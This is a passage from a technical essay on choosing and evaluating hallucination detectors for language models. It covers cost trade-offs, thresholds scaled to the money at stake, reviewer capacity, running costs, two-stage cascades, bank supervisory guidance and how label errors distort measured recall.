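| HalluDetect (Llama 3.1) | 0.55 | 0.81 | 19.4 | 67 |

Per 100 hallucinations, HHEM catches about 4 more than the GPT-4o-mini version of HalluDetect but raises about 175 more false alarms. It therefore has the lower expected cost only if a miss costs more than about 43 false alarms. LettuceDetect is never the best choice, because HalluDetect has a lower expected cost when a miss costs less than that, and HHEM does when it costs more. The Llama version of HalluDetect is preferable to the GPT-4o-mini version only if a miss costs slightly less than a false alarm.

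The break-even ratio of 43 is probably too high. The annotators used HalluDetect to help label the conversations, so they may have overlooked hallucinations that it didn't flag. Any they overlooked would inflate HalluDetect's recall, and any of those that HHEM caught would be counted as false alarms. If 10 of HHEM's 175 extra false alarms were actually hallucinations, the ratio would fall to about 12. The published figures are also averages over conversations, and totals over all 115 conversations could give a different ratio.

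False alarms also differ in how much harm they do. Anaokar and colleagues found that the two older detectors often flagged suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks. If the system deletes flagged text, losing an offer of further help does little harm, but losing the correct phone number of a consumer court could stop someone from filing a complaint. If a lawyer reviews the flags instead, every false alarm takes time, regardless of its content. In a typical conversation with four hallucinations, HHEM would give the lawyer about ten false alarms and HalluDetect about three.

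HalluDetect's misses can affect the people using the chatbot. For example, it failed to flag a false street address for an airline's office, and a customer might have sent a complaint there. An operator worried about such errors may gain more from improving the chatbot than from switching detectors. In simulated conversations, a version of the chatbot that divided the work among several specialised roles reduced hallucinations from 0.82 to 0.42 per turn. HalluDetect counted these hallucinations, so both rates include its false alarms.

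### When the sum at stake changes the threshold

In finance, the loss from an error often depends on the amount of money involved, so one cost ratio can't suit every case. Research on fraud detection has long accounted for this. The table adds two payment amounts to Elkan's 2001 example, in which a bank earns 2% on a genuine card payment it approves, loses $20 if it refuses a genuine payment, and gains $20 if it refuses a fraudulent one. Each cost in the table is the difference between the bank's return from the right decision and its return from the wrong one.

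| Payment | Cost of approving a fraud | Cost of refusing a genuine payment | Cost ratio | Refuse if fraud is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $30 | $20.20 | 1.5 | 40% |
| $100 | $120 | $22 | 5.5 | 15.5% |
| $1,000 | $1,020 | $40 | 25.5 | 3.8% |
| $10,000 | $10,020 | $220 | 45.5 | 2.1% |

The threshold falls quickly at first and then levels off at just under 2%. For large payments, the bank's lost earnings from a false alarm grow in proportion to the amount, so the cost ratio never exceeds 50. A hallucination detector could face the same limit, because holding up a large trade to check a figure may cost far more than holding up a small one. A larger sum therefore doesn't always justify a much lower threshold.

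Measuring recall by value shows whether a detector catches the errors that put the most money at risk. Suppose a set of reports contains three false figures that put $1,000, $10,000 and $1 million at risk. A detector that catches the first two has a recall of 67%, but it protects only 1.1% of the money.

The loss from a hallucinated figure is harder to estimate than the loss from a payment because the amount on the page may itself be wrong. If a model writes $3 million instead of $3 billion, a system that sets its threshold by the stated figure will be too lenient. It would be safer to set the threshold by the size of the loan or investment that depends on the report. The loss also depends on how wrong the figure is and whether the error changes anyone's decision. Overstating a company's debt by 1% may have no effect, while leaving out most of it could lead a bank to make a bad loan.

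### Wrong figures and wrong characterisations

A reader can check a figure against its source, as a lawyer can look up a citation. A claim that debt "remained stable" is harder to check because the reader has to decide what counts as stable. The cost of an error is also harder to estimate because the claim gives no amount, although it could lead to as bad an investment as a wrong figure could.

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested detection of both kinds of error in summaries of financial text. They compared the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B-Instruct with versions they had trained further on financial writing, using 160 synthetic passages and 80 excerpts from companies' annual reports. By their automatic count, invented currency amounts appeared in about 5% of the original model's summaries, 82.5% of those from the version trained on financial language,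 and 90.8% of those from a version also trained on calculations. One excerpt said that a division's revenue had risen by 142%. The further-trained models' summaries gave the growth as 13% and 11%, and both added a total revenue of $1.3 billion that wasn't in the excerpt.

Their automatic detector sorts errors into three levels. Overt errors are unsupported amounts with a currency sign or name, such as "USD 1.3 billion". Magnitude errors are unsupported large numbers with no currency, such as "3.3 billion". Implicit errors are unsupported claims about trends or conditions, such as a claim that debt is stable. Two people checked the detector on summaries of 50 passages. The table gives its error rates on the cases where they agreed, and their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement).

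| | Miss rate | FPR | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 1.1% (1 of 88) | 13.0% (7 of 54) | 0.88 |
| Magnitude | 46.6% (34 of 73) | 3.8% (2 of 53) | 0.66 |
| Implicit | 45.7% (16 of 35) | 12.0% (9 of 75) | 0.45 |

The detector's miss rate therefore depends on how the model writes a number, not on how much money is at stake. "USD 3.3 billion" and "3.3 billion" can mislead an investor equally, but the detector is far more likely to miss the second. But the gap may overstate the practical danger. Of the 34 missed magnitude errors, 32 came from passages without any absolute amounts, where the further-trained models nearly always invented a currency amount, so many of these summaries had probably already received an overt flag that would prompt someone to check them. The people also often disagreed about whether to count the "3.3 billion" in "USD 3.3 billion" as a separate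 magnitude error.

All these rates come from few cases, and leaving out disagreements removes some of the hardest ones. Even with the disagreements included, the counts add up to 150 summaries per level, although Li and Liu describe a check of 200. The results suggest that the detector is much better at finding overt errors, but 46.6% is only a rough estimate of its miss rate.

When an operator switches to a better model, a detector's overt flags can become mostly false alarms. In six of the seven overt false alarms, the original model had correctly copied an amount such as "$5 million" from an annual report, and the detector flagged it because of the currency sign. On the 40 annual-report excerpts that contained amounts, the detector found overt errors in 35% of that model's summaries. Li and Liu inspected these errors and found that they were not genuine hallucinations, so nearly all the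 flags would have wasted an analyst's time.

These false alarms also undermine Li and Liu's proposal to deploy a model only if the detector finds overt errors in fewer than 5% of its outputs. With an FPR of 13%, the detector would flag about 13% of the outputs of a model that never invented an amount, and the model would fail the test. Li and Liu propose looser limits for magnitude errors (10%) and implicit errors (15%), but they don't justify any of the three by the losses such errors cause, so a bank that wanted to limit its losses would need different numbers.

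### What bank supervisors ask for

US supervisors don't give banks those numbers. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the potential for financial harm from relying on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says checks should be stricter for models with greater materiality, which depends on what the model is for and how much business relies on it. It also says banks should compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, investigate persistent deviations beyond their own performance thresholds, and keep monitoring the model as conditions change. This includes validating models bought from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

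This guidance covers language models only indirectly. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, excludes generative AI because it is new and changing rapidly. It also says that banks won't face supervisory criticism merely for not complying with it. The Federal Reserve's version says that a bank's general risk management should still determine the controls for excluded tools.

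The exclusion could lead banks to treat hallucination detectors differently even when they do the same job. The guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates, and it applies to AI that isn't generative. On a plain reading, it could cover a trained classifier that gives each answer a hallucination score, but not the language model that wrote the answer or a second language model acting as judge. It would probably also exclude a fixed rule that searches for currency signs. A bank that followed the guidance literally might validate one detector thoroughly and another not at all.

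In November 2026, the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners who assess banks' use of "super intelligence", its term for AI that includes generative and agentic systems. The framework covers uses including credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service (OCC, 2026). According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it creates no new requirements but suggests that banks consider human approval for consequential decisions, continuous monitoring and ways to reverse harmful actions. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes the framework's central idea as oversight that intensifies as the potential consequences grow.

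That idea is compatible with thresholds that vary with the sum at stake, but a bank still has to choose them. It could meet the recommendation for human approval by sending every summary of a large loan to an analyst and using a detector only for smaller loans. For the smaller loans, the bank could carry out the kind of outcomes analysis that the April guidance describes by comparing the detector's flags with later corrections. To find misses as well as false alarms, it would also have to check a sample of the summaries that the detector passed.

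### Whose costs set the threshold

The provider that sells a detector, the professional who uses it, and the client who depends on the result may want different thresholds. Suppose a detector checks whether the cases in a brief support the lawyer's points. The table uses invented costs, and the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. The lawyer absorbs the $50 cost of a needless check under a fixed fee, but the client pays it under hourly billing.

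| | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm, fixed fee | Best threshold, fixed fee | Cost of a false alarm, hourly billing | Best threshold, hourly billing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | $20 | $5 | 20% | $5 | 20% |
| Lawyer | $1,000 | $50 | 4.8% | $0 | 0% |
| Client | $4,000 | $0 | 0% | $50 | 1.2% |
| All three together | $5,020 | $55 | 1.1% | $55 | 1.1% |

A threshold of 0% means checking everything. The fee arrangement changes which threshold the lawyer and the client prefer, but not which is best for the three parties together, because someone always pays for the check. The provider wants the highest threshold because it loses something when it annoys its users, while most of the harm from a miss falls on others. A lawyer who accepts the provider's default setting will therefore get too few flags.

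The court cases fit this pattern. In *Flycatcher*, the client lost the case because of the lawyer's citations. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes another New York case, in which the court sanctioned the plaintiff over a series of motions, nearly all of which showed signs of AI fabrication. Errors can also hurt a party whose own side didn't use AI. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent authorities, so the winning party lost what it had won. None of the 50 decisions in Charlotin's list records a penalty against the maker of an AI tool, although three involved specialised legal products. The makers weren't parties to those cases, so this doesn't show that they could never be liable.

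The table leaves out the losses that misses cause the opposing side and the court. In a January 2026 ruling cited by The Straits Times, a New York judge warned that false citations waste the time and money of both. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports judges' complaints that false citations distract them from the merits of cases. Counting these costs would lower the best joint threshold further. When a court orders a lawyer to pay the other side's fees, it shifts part of the cost to the person who could have prevented the error. If the expected cost of a miss to the lawyer in the table rose from $1,000 to $5,000, the lawyer's best threshold under a fixed fee would fall from 4.8% to 1.0%, close to the joint one.

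A client who relies on an analyst's summary of a company is in much the same position as a litigant, because the client's money is at risk but the analyst does the checking. Banks can shift some of the cost of errors to their suppliers by contract, and the National Law Review article on the OCC framework recommends that they consider AI-specific contractual protections. A supplier that had to compensate the bank for missed errors would have a reason to choose a lower default threshold.

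In fraud detection, a bank that reimburses victims bears the cost of a missed fraud, but much of the inconvenience of a refused genuine payment falls on the customer. Elkan's $20 covers only what the customer's annoyance costs the bank. If a refusal also cost the customer $30 in time and embarrassment, the probability of fraud at which the bank should refuse a $100 payment would rise from 15.5% to 30%. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore refuse too many genuine payments, whereas a lawyer on a fixed fee who counts only their own losses will check too few citations.

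## How review time, delay and computing costs change the choice

Besides the harm done by its errors, a detector takes computing power to score every output, may make users wait for the score, and requires someone to review every flag, including the correct ones. These demands can change which of two detectors is the better choice, and they can make a detector with high recall unworkable.

### The full operating cost

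If a person reviews every flag,

operating cost = misses × harm of a miss + flags × cost of a review + outputs × (computing cost + cost of delay).

If a false alarm does harm beyond taking up a reviewer's time, such as delaying a treatment, the operator should also count that harm for each false alarm.

The two-cost sum left out the time reviewers spend on catches. Moving from Detector A to Detector B removes 80 misses but adds 1,060 flags, so B is the better choice only if a miss is worse than 13.25 reviews, compared with 12.25 when reviews of catches are left out. The break-even ratio always rises by one, because each extra catch needs one extra review. This hardly matters when hallucinations are rare, but when half of all outputs are hallucinated, the ratio rises from 0.25 to 1.25.

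If each flag takes five minutes to review, A's 590 flags take about 49 hours and B's 1,650 take about 138. B catches 80 more hallucinations for the extra 88 hours, or one for every 66 minutes of review. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, B is worthwhile when a missed hallucination does more than about $66 of harm.

Computing costs would barely change the break-even harm. If B cost $5 more than A per thousand outputs, the extra $50 for 10,000 outputs would raise it by 63 cents. Delay can matter more because it affects everyone, including the 98% of users whose answers are correct. One extra second on each of 10,000 answers adds up to 2.8 hours of waiting, as long as it takes to review 33 flags. If B took ten seconds longer than A and users' time were also worth $60 an hour, the break-even harm would rise by about $21. An operator can avoid the wait by showing the answer before the detector finishes,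 but users may then act on it before the flag arrives.

### When reviewers can check only 600 flags

So far, we have assumed that the operator can always pay for more reviews. Many operators have a fixed number of reviewers, who can check only a limited number of outputs. Whether someone checks an answer then depends on how suspicious the other answers look, as well as on its own score.

When reviewers can check only K outputs, the relevant measures are precision at K and recall at K. Precision at K is the share of the K highest-scoring outputs that are hallucinated, and recall at K is the share of all hallucinations that are among those K outputs. The table gives both for the worked example when reviewers can check 600 outputs. The third row assumes that 130 of the 180 hallucinations that B catches are among its 600 highest-scoring outputs.

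| | Catches | Precision at 600 | Recall at 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 590 flags and 10 other answers | 100 | 16.7% | 50% |
| 600 of B's flags, picked at random | 65 | 10.9% | 33% |
| B's 600 highest scores | 130 | 21.7% | 65% |
| A perfect ranking | 200 | 33.3% | 100% |

This many reviewers can't achieve B's recall of 0.90. If B returns only "flag" or "pass", they can't pick out the 600 flags most likely to be hallucinations, and they will catch fewer hallucinations than with A. If B returns a useful score, they may catch more. The operator needs to know how many hallucinations are among B's top 600 flags, which neither its recall nor its AUROC shows.

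The best detector can change with K. Detectors C and D had the same AUROC on six outputs, but if reviewers can check only two outputs, C finds two hallucinations and D finds one. If they can check four, C still finds two but D finds three.

Precision at K depends on the base rate, as ordinary precision does, and both measures depend on how many outputs the K are chosen from. A tester should therefore report K, the number of outputs and the base rate alongside either measure.

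When errors differ in harm, reviewers should start with the checks that prevent the most expected harm per minute. Suppose a wrong opening time does 1 unit of harm and a wrong dose does 50. A dose with a 5% chance of being wrong has an expected harm of 2.5 units, and an opening time with a 60% chance has 0.6. If checking the dose takes ten minutes and checking the opening time takes two, reviewers should check the opening time first, because that prevents 0.30 units per minute, compared with 0.25 for the dose. A tester could compare detectors by how much harm reviewers prevent in a fixed number of hours.

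A conference can rank all its references before anyone starts checking, but a chatbot's answers arrive one at a time. Its operator can flag roughly the top 600 by setting the threshold at the score that 6% of recent answers reached. The number of flags will still vary, so some flagged answers will have to wait for review.

### When flags arrive faster than reviewers clear them

Suppose the system produces 10,000 answers every two weeks, and one reviewer can clear 600 flags in that time. B raises 1,650 flags, so the backlog grows by 1,050 every two weeks, without limit. After eight weeks, 4,200 flags are waiting, which is 14 weeks' work for the reviewer. If the system withholds flagged answers until they are reviewed, users face increasingly long waits. If it shows them in the meantime, the reviewer will get to many of the errors B caught too late to help.

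A's 590 flags are within the reviewer's capacity, but only just. Flags arrive unevenly, and with so little spare time, the reviewer takes a long time to recover from a busy spell. In the simplest queueing model, flags arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average. The average wait is then

average review time × u ÷ (1 − u),

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that the flags take up. With A, u is 98.3%, and a flag waits almost five working hours on average. If the reviewer had time for 700 flags, u would be 84.3% and the average wait would fall to 27 minutes. An operator should therefore set the threshold to produce fewer flags than reviewers can clear.

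Asking the reviewer to work faster would shorten the queue but could lead to the careless handling associated with alert fatigue. If the operator can't add reviewers, raising the threshold or dropping the lowest-scoring flags is better than leaving flags unreviewed just because they came last in the queue.

### What detectors cost to run

Detectors that need extra answers from the model usually take far longer to run than those that reuse the original answer. For the OpenHalDet benchmark, Li and colleagues timed detectors on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets, using Llama-3.2-3B on one graphics processor. The table gives times for seven detectors, along with their average AUROC in the benchmark's main question-answering tests of the same model.

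| Detector | Extra answers per output | Seconds per 100 outputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA, a trained probe | 0 | 4.6 | 0.760 |
| Model states its confidence | 1 | 10.9 | 0.630 |
| Model judges its own answer | 1 | 173.9 | 0.685 |
| LN-Entropy | 5 | 435.3 | 0.697 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 443.8 | 0.660 |
| SelfCheckGPT (BERTScore version) | 5 | 444.0 | 0.712 |

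LN-Entropy, which measures how improbable the sampled answers are after adjusting for their length, takes nearly 100 times as long as perplexity. For 10,000 outputs, that would be about 12 hours of processing instead of 7.5 minutes. The extra time does not improve detection on these question-answering tests, where perplexity matches or beats every method that samples five answers. Li and colleagues found repeated sampling more competitive on reasoning and code.

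The time depends mostly on how much extra text the model writes. The model wrote about three tokens per output to state its confidence, 68 to judge its own answer, and 224 in total for the five sampled answers. These answers were short, so a system that writes several paragraphs would take much longer to produce each sample. A system that already draws several answers for another purpose would need little extra time.

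Li and colleagues also list AUROCs from the timing runs, but those runs were too small to judge trained detectors fairly. SAPLMA, trained on at most 60 examples per dataset, had an AUROC of only 0.583.

Two of the published times could mislead an operator. SAR, which also uses five extra answers, is listed at only 5.1 seconds. Its scoring step alone takes about that long, so the listed time probably excludes generating the answers, and the full time would be close to 440 seconds. Semantic entropy probes have the longest time, at 453 seconds, because the runs included sampling answers to train them. Once trained, a probe scores an output in less than a thousandth of a second. Training happens once, so an operator can spread the time it takes over every later output, while semantic entropy needs five new samples each time.

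*HalluScan* measures computation by counting extra passes through the language model. On 600 answers from small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, its best method had an AUROC of 0.688 and used five extra passes. A separate classifier that checks whether evidence supports the answer had an AUROC of 0.584 and is counted as using none, although the paper says a language model first splits each answer into claims. The count also leaves out the time the classifier takes to run.

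The paper also proposes a router that estimates each answer's risk and sends 40% of answers to the classifier and 60% to two methods that use five passes. This lowers the average to three passes per answer, with an estimated AUROC of 0.634. That estimate, which the paper calls an upper bound, is the average of the three methods' AUROCs, weighted by the share of answers each receives. By the same arithmetic, sending a random 60% of answers to the best method and the rest to the classifier would give an AUROC of 0.646 with the same average number of passes, so the estimate is no evidence that choosing answers by risk helps.

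Anaokar and colleagues' legal chatbot processed an average of 27,538 tokens per conversation, and HalluDetect processed 69,402 to check the whole conversation, 2.52 times as many. HalluDetect made 23 calls to a language model, compared with the chatbot's 11. They estimate that checking one conversation takes 1,388 seconds, or about three minutes per turn. The true time is probably shorter, because they assume a speed of 50 tokens per second for all text, and models read much faster than they write. They consider the running time practical for checking conversations afterwards.

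HalluDetect's extra computing could easily pay for itself if a lawyer reviews the flags. It raises about seven fewer false alarms per conversation than HHEM, which would save 35 minutes of the lawyer's time at five minutes a flag. Checking a conversation with HalluDetect would cost 7 cents at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

### Catching an error while the model is still writing

A linear probe adds little delay because it uses activations that the model already computes to choose the next token. Obeso and colleagues read these activations about 95% of the way through the model's layers. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe then needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 70 billion for the model itself. The score for one token is ready before the model has finished choosing the next.

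A system that checks each claim against outside sources may have to split one sentence into tens of claims and run several searches and model calls for each. Obeso and colleagues consider such systems too slow to use during generation. Labelling their probe's training data by web search was expensive, but they found that they could use labels on one model's answers to train probes for other models.

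Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probe also runs in the same pass, but it is harder to add to a working system because it can change the model's writing. They limit this by penalising such changes during training. An operator who wanted the original model's exact wording would have to run a second, unmodified copy, which would roughly double the computation.

Recall does not depend on how quickly a detector flags an error. A false date flagged 200 tokens late still counts as caught, though a reader may already have copied it down. Suppose one detector flags 70% of hallucinated entities as they appear and misses the rest. Another flags 50% as they appear and a further 40% about 100 tokens later. The second has higher recall by the end of the answer, 0.90 against 0.70, but the first protects more people who read the answer as it is generated.

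An operator can compensate for some of this lag by delaying the display of the text. If the model writes 50 tokens per second and the system shows each token two seconds late, a flag raised 100 tokens after an error can still keep the error off the screen. Users notice the delay only once, at the start of the answer.

A tester can account for delay by measuring recall within a fixed limit, such as 20 or 100 tokens after the error, and counting a later flag as a miss. The average number of tokens between an error and its flag covers only the errors caught, so a detector could improve that average by missing every error that takes a long time to recognise. The tester should start counting at the token that makes the text false, such as the last digits of a wrong year.

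The timing of false alarms matters too. If a system stops writing at the first flag, the user loses almost the whole answer to a false alarm near the start, but only a sentence or two to one near the end.

### Letting a cheap check go first

A two-stage system runs a cheap check on every output and sends only the cases it can't settle to a slower, more expensive one. The average computing cost per output is then

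cost of the cheap check + share passed on × cost of the expensive check.

Kim and colleagues built such a system, which they call a cascade, for checking citations. Their tool bibtex-updater marks each reference as verified, hallucinated or uncertain, and a language model with access to lookup tools examines only the uncertain ones. In a test on 1,119 references, the tool settled 882 and passed the other 237 to the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, recall was 0.990 and FPR was 0.037, counting references that neither stage could settle as flags. In an earlier run, Sonnet examined every reference itself and could consult the same tool. Recall was the same, but FPR was 0.431.

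Kim and colleagues explain that the cascade has fewer false alarms partly because few references reach the model. Judging by their counts, the model seems to have contributed very little. Of the 237 uncertain references, Sonnet called 151 hallucinated, cleared two and left 84 undecided, so the cascade flagged 235 of them. Flagging all 237 without a model would have given a recall of at least 0.990 and an FPR of about 0.04. GPT-5.1 did worse in the same role: it cleared 11 references, at least ten of which were hallucinated, and recall fell to 0.974.

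The low FPR therefore came from the first stage, bibtex-updater, which verified about 492 of the 513 genuine references. Kim and colleagues developed this tool alongside the benchmark, and they treat both its results and the cascade's as an upper bound. They leave tests with other first stages to future work. The cascade's FPR was 0.058 on a second set of references. When bibtex-updater ran alone on the first set, flagging its undecided references gave an FPR of 0.140, so its ability to verify genuine references also seems to vary between runs.

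If the cascade's error rates on the first set held for a conference where 2% of references are hallucinated, it would flag 56 of every thousand references, compared with 176 for Sonnet working from memory. At the FPR of 0.058, the cascade would flag 77. The first stage would also pass fewer than 5% of references to the model, instead of the 21% it passed in the test, because most of the 237 uncertain references in the test were hallucinated.

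Operators can also use the second stage to check every flag from the first. Suppose a slower detector checks B's 1,650 flags, keeping 95% of the true ones and removing 80% of the false ones. Reviewers would then receive 171 true flags and 294 false ones. These 465 flags fit within the limit of 600, and reviewers would catch 71 more hallucinations than with A.

The invented second detector is only this useful if its mistakes differ from B's. If both detectors miss the same convincing errors, or wrongly flag the same unusual phrases, adding a second stage helps much less. An operator should therefore measure the second stage on the outputs that the first stage passes to it. The second stage also can't catch hallucinations that the first stage clears without passing on, so recall can't exceed the share of hallucinations that the first stage either flags or passes to the second.

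### Reporting delay and cost

An operator should report both the median and the 90th percentile of delay, because users also notice the slowest responses. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-235B had a shorter median time per reference than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (5.2 seconds against 7.3), but its slowest tenth of requests took at least 17.6 seconds, compared with 9.2 for Sonnet. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the longest delays to pauses before retrying failed requests. These pauses may reflect the hosting service more than the model, but they still lengthen the wait for users.

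If a two-stage system sends only 5% of outputs to a slow second check, that check may not affect the median or 90th-percentile delay, but it would raise the 99th percentile.

The table combines computing and review costs for 1,000 references, 20 of them hallucinated. It is based on the verifiers' recall and FPR on HALLMARK and an assumed $5 of reviewer time per flag. Kim and colleagues estimated the computing costs from May 2026 list prices, mostly by assuming a fixed number of tokens per reference. "Sonnet with lookups" is the version that could consult bibtex-updater on every reference.

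| Verifier | Computing | Flags | Review hours | Total cost per hallucination caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $3.30 | 59 | 4.9 | $31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | 169 | 14.1 | $47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | 176 | 14.7 | $48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.38 | 108 | 9.0 | $54 |
| Sonnet with lookups | $13.25 | 442 | 36.8 | $112 |
| GPT-5.1 | $1.55 | 420 | 35.0 | $125 |
| Qwen3-235B | $0.17 | 540 | 45.0 | $157 |
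| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.25 | 706 | 58.8 | $194 |

Computing makes up less than 2% of the total in every row. The two models cheapest to run cost the most per hallucination caught, because reviewers spend so long on their false alarms. The computing costs listed for the two Gemini models are lower bounds because they exclude reasoning tokens, but the ranking would stay the same even if they were several times higher.

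An average cost per hallucination caught can still mislead, because the easiest hallucinations bring it down. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest average but misses more than half of the hallucinated references. Claude Opus 4.7 would catch about nine more per thousand references and cost about $554 more, or $64 for each extra catch. A conference willing to pay $50 to keep a fabricated reference out of print might choose Opus because its average is $47, even though the extra catches cost more than $50 each.

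## Whether benchmark error rates hold in use

Most figures calculated from a benchmark, including the cost of each extra catch, hold in use only if the detector makes errors at the same rates as in the test. This is true whether people judge detectors by ranking, a false-alarm limit, expected cost or the answers left after abstention. Recall and FPR don't change merely because hallucinations become rarer, but wrong reference labels can distort them, and a new model, prompt or date can shift them. A new definition of hallucination can also reclassify catches as false alarms.

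### Labels based on word overlap

Many tests of question-answering detectors take their labels from ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, then calculates F1 from the share of each text that the series covers. Testers commonly treat a score below 0.3 as a hallucination. Suppose the reference answer to "Who painted Guernica?" is "Picasso". The answer "The painting Guernica is by Picasso" scores 0.29 and counts as hallucinated, because only one of its six words matches. If the reference were "Pablo Picasso", the answer "Pablo Neruda" would score 0.50 and count as correct.

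Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much such labels affect results. They tested six detectors on answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to three question sets, using ROUGE-L labels and then labels from GPT-4o-mini as judge. With the judge's labels, AUROC was lower in 28 of the 36 comparisons and higher in eight. The largest fall was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to real Google queries, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides the fall by the lower figure, but relative to the original figure the drop is 31%. Since random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

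Changing the labels also changed which detector ranked highest. Semantic entropy had the highest AUROC in only one of the six combinations of model and question set with ROUGE-L labels, but in all six with the judge's labels. The detector that ranked highest most often with ROUGE-L labels, which measures how varied a model's activations are, never did so with the judge's labels.

Answer length probably explains part of this. Long correct answers tend to get low ROUGE-L scores, so a detector can appear to work merely by rating long answers as more likely to be hallucinated. Janiak and colleagues found that simple length measures, such as average answer length, could match or beat complex methods, including semantic entropy.

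The judge makes mistakes too. Three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers, in a sample balanced to include cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. They rated as correct about 60% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong and 26% of those that the judge marked wrong. Both figures might be lower in a random sample.

Agreement between two automatic labelling methods is weak evidence that either is right. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods with human labels on five sets of dialogues and questions, and found that the methods correlated weakly with one another. Two methods overlapped heavily on two of the sets, but only because both labelled every response as hallucinated. A classifier trained on dialogue had an F1 score, averaged over both classes, of 0.83 on one dialogue set and 0.49 on another, which is worse than guessing.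 GPT-4 was the most consistent, with scores from 0.66 to 0.84.

### What label errors do to measured recall

Even fairly accurate labels can make measured recall meaningless when hallucinations are rare. Suppose that a tester labelled the worked example's 10,000 answers with the system of Obeso and colleagues, that the system kept the 80.6% recall and 15.8% FPR it had on planted errors, and that its mistakes were independent of the detectors'. It would mark 161 of the 200 hallucinated answers as hallucinated, along with 1,548 of the 9,800 correct ones. A perfect detector would flag only the 200 hallucinated answers, so it would appear to catch 161 of about 1,710 hallucinations, a recall of about 9%.

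That share, 9.4%, is the labeller's precision, so it depends on the base rate. The table shows what the tester would see at a base rate of 2%.

| | True recall | Measured recall | True FPR | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 50% | 9.2% | 5% | 5.2% |
| Detector B | 90% | 22.1% | 15% | 15.4% |
| Perfect detector | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 0.5% |

B appears to have more than twice the recall of a perfect detector because most of the answers labelled as hallucinated are actually correct, and B gets credit for flagging many of them. The measured FPRs are much closer to the true ones because nearly all the answers labelled as correct are correct. At a base rate of 20%, the perfect detector's measured recall rises to 56%, still slightly below B's 57%.

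Obeso and colleagues used prompts that led the models to hallucinate often, so label errors probably distorted their results much less than this. They acknowledge that the errors limit how well any detector can appear to perform. They counted an entity as hallucinated when the search found too little information to decide, so true but obscure facts were likely to be mislabeled.

A tester who knows the labeller's error rates can correct the base rate:

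true base rate = (share labelled as hallucinated − f) ÷ (s − f),

where s and f are the labeller's recall and FPR. In the example, this gives (17.1% − 15.8%) ÷ (80.6% − 15.8%) = 2%. But the correction is fragile. If the labeller's FPR were really 14.8%, the estimate would be 3.5%, and if it were 16.8%, the estimate would be 0.5%. An FPR measured on paraphrased Wikipedia passages could easily be off by a percentage point on medical notes.

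Labellers and detectors can also make the same mistakes, which makes a detector look better than it is. Kim and colleagues found that they had originally labelled 52 real papers as hallucinated. When they asked three language models to label these papers and 80 real-world hallucinations, the majority verdict was right on 97.5% of the hallucinations but only 33% of the real papers. A benchmark that relied on such labels would have counted a verifier's false alarms on those papers as correct detections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 19 of the 27 in the main test set, and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged eight.

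Testers can spot some bad labels by comparing the labelled base rate with earlier results. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with labels based on word overlap. The AUROCs ranged from 0.46 to 0.59, compared with 0.69 to 0.89 for the same detectors on trivia questions. About 60% of the two models' answers were labelled as correct, but published results for models of that size are below 30%, so the labels were evidently at fault.

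### A different model

Mittal and Mittal also used the trivia questions to test whether the best detector for one small model is the best for another. They used two 3-billion-parameter models, compressed to run on a phone or laptop. The "lexical overlap" detector measures how many words the model's answer shares with five further answers, and the "token margin" detector uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

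| AUROC | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| Token margin | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.892 |

Semantic entropy ranks last for Llama and first for Qwen, and the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.80. The data are too weak to support Mittal and Mittal's conclusion that the ranking inverts. Two unrelated rankings of four detectors would have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six. Qwen also answered only five of the 200 questions correctly, so a single correct answer could change an AUROC by up to 0.20, while the four detectors are within 0.04 of each other. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that a ranking will transfer from one model to another.

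There is better evidence for one way performance depends on the model. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) sampled three answers per question from four models and separated hallucinations where most samples gave the same wrong answer from those where the answers scattered. The repeated errors, which detectors based on disagreement tend to miss, made up 16% to 77% of the hallucinations, depending on the model and question set.

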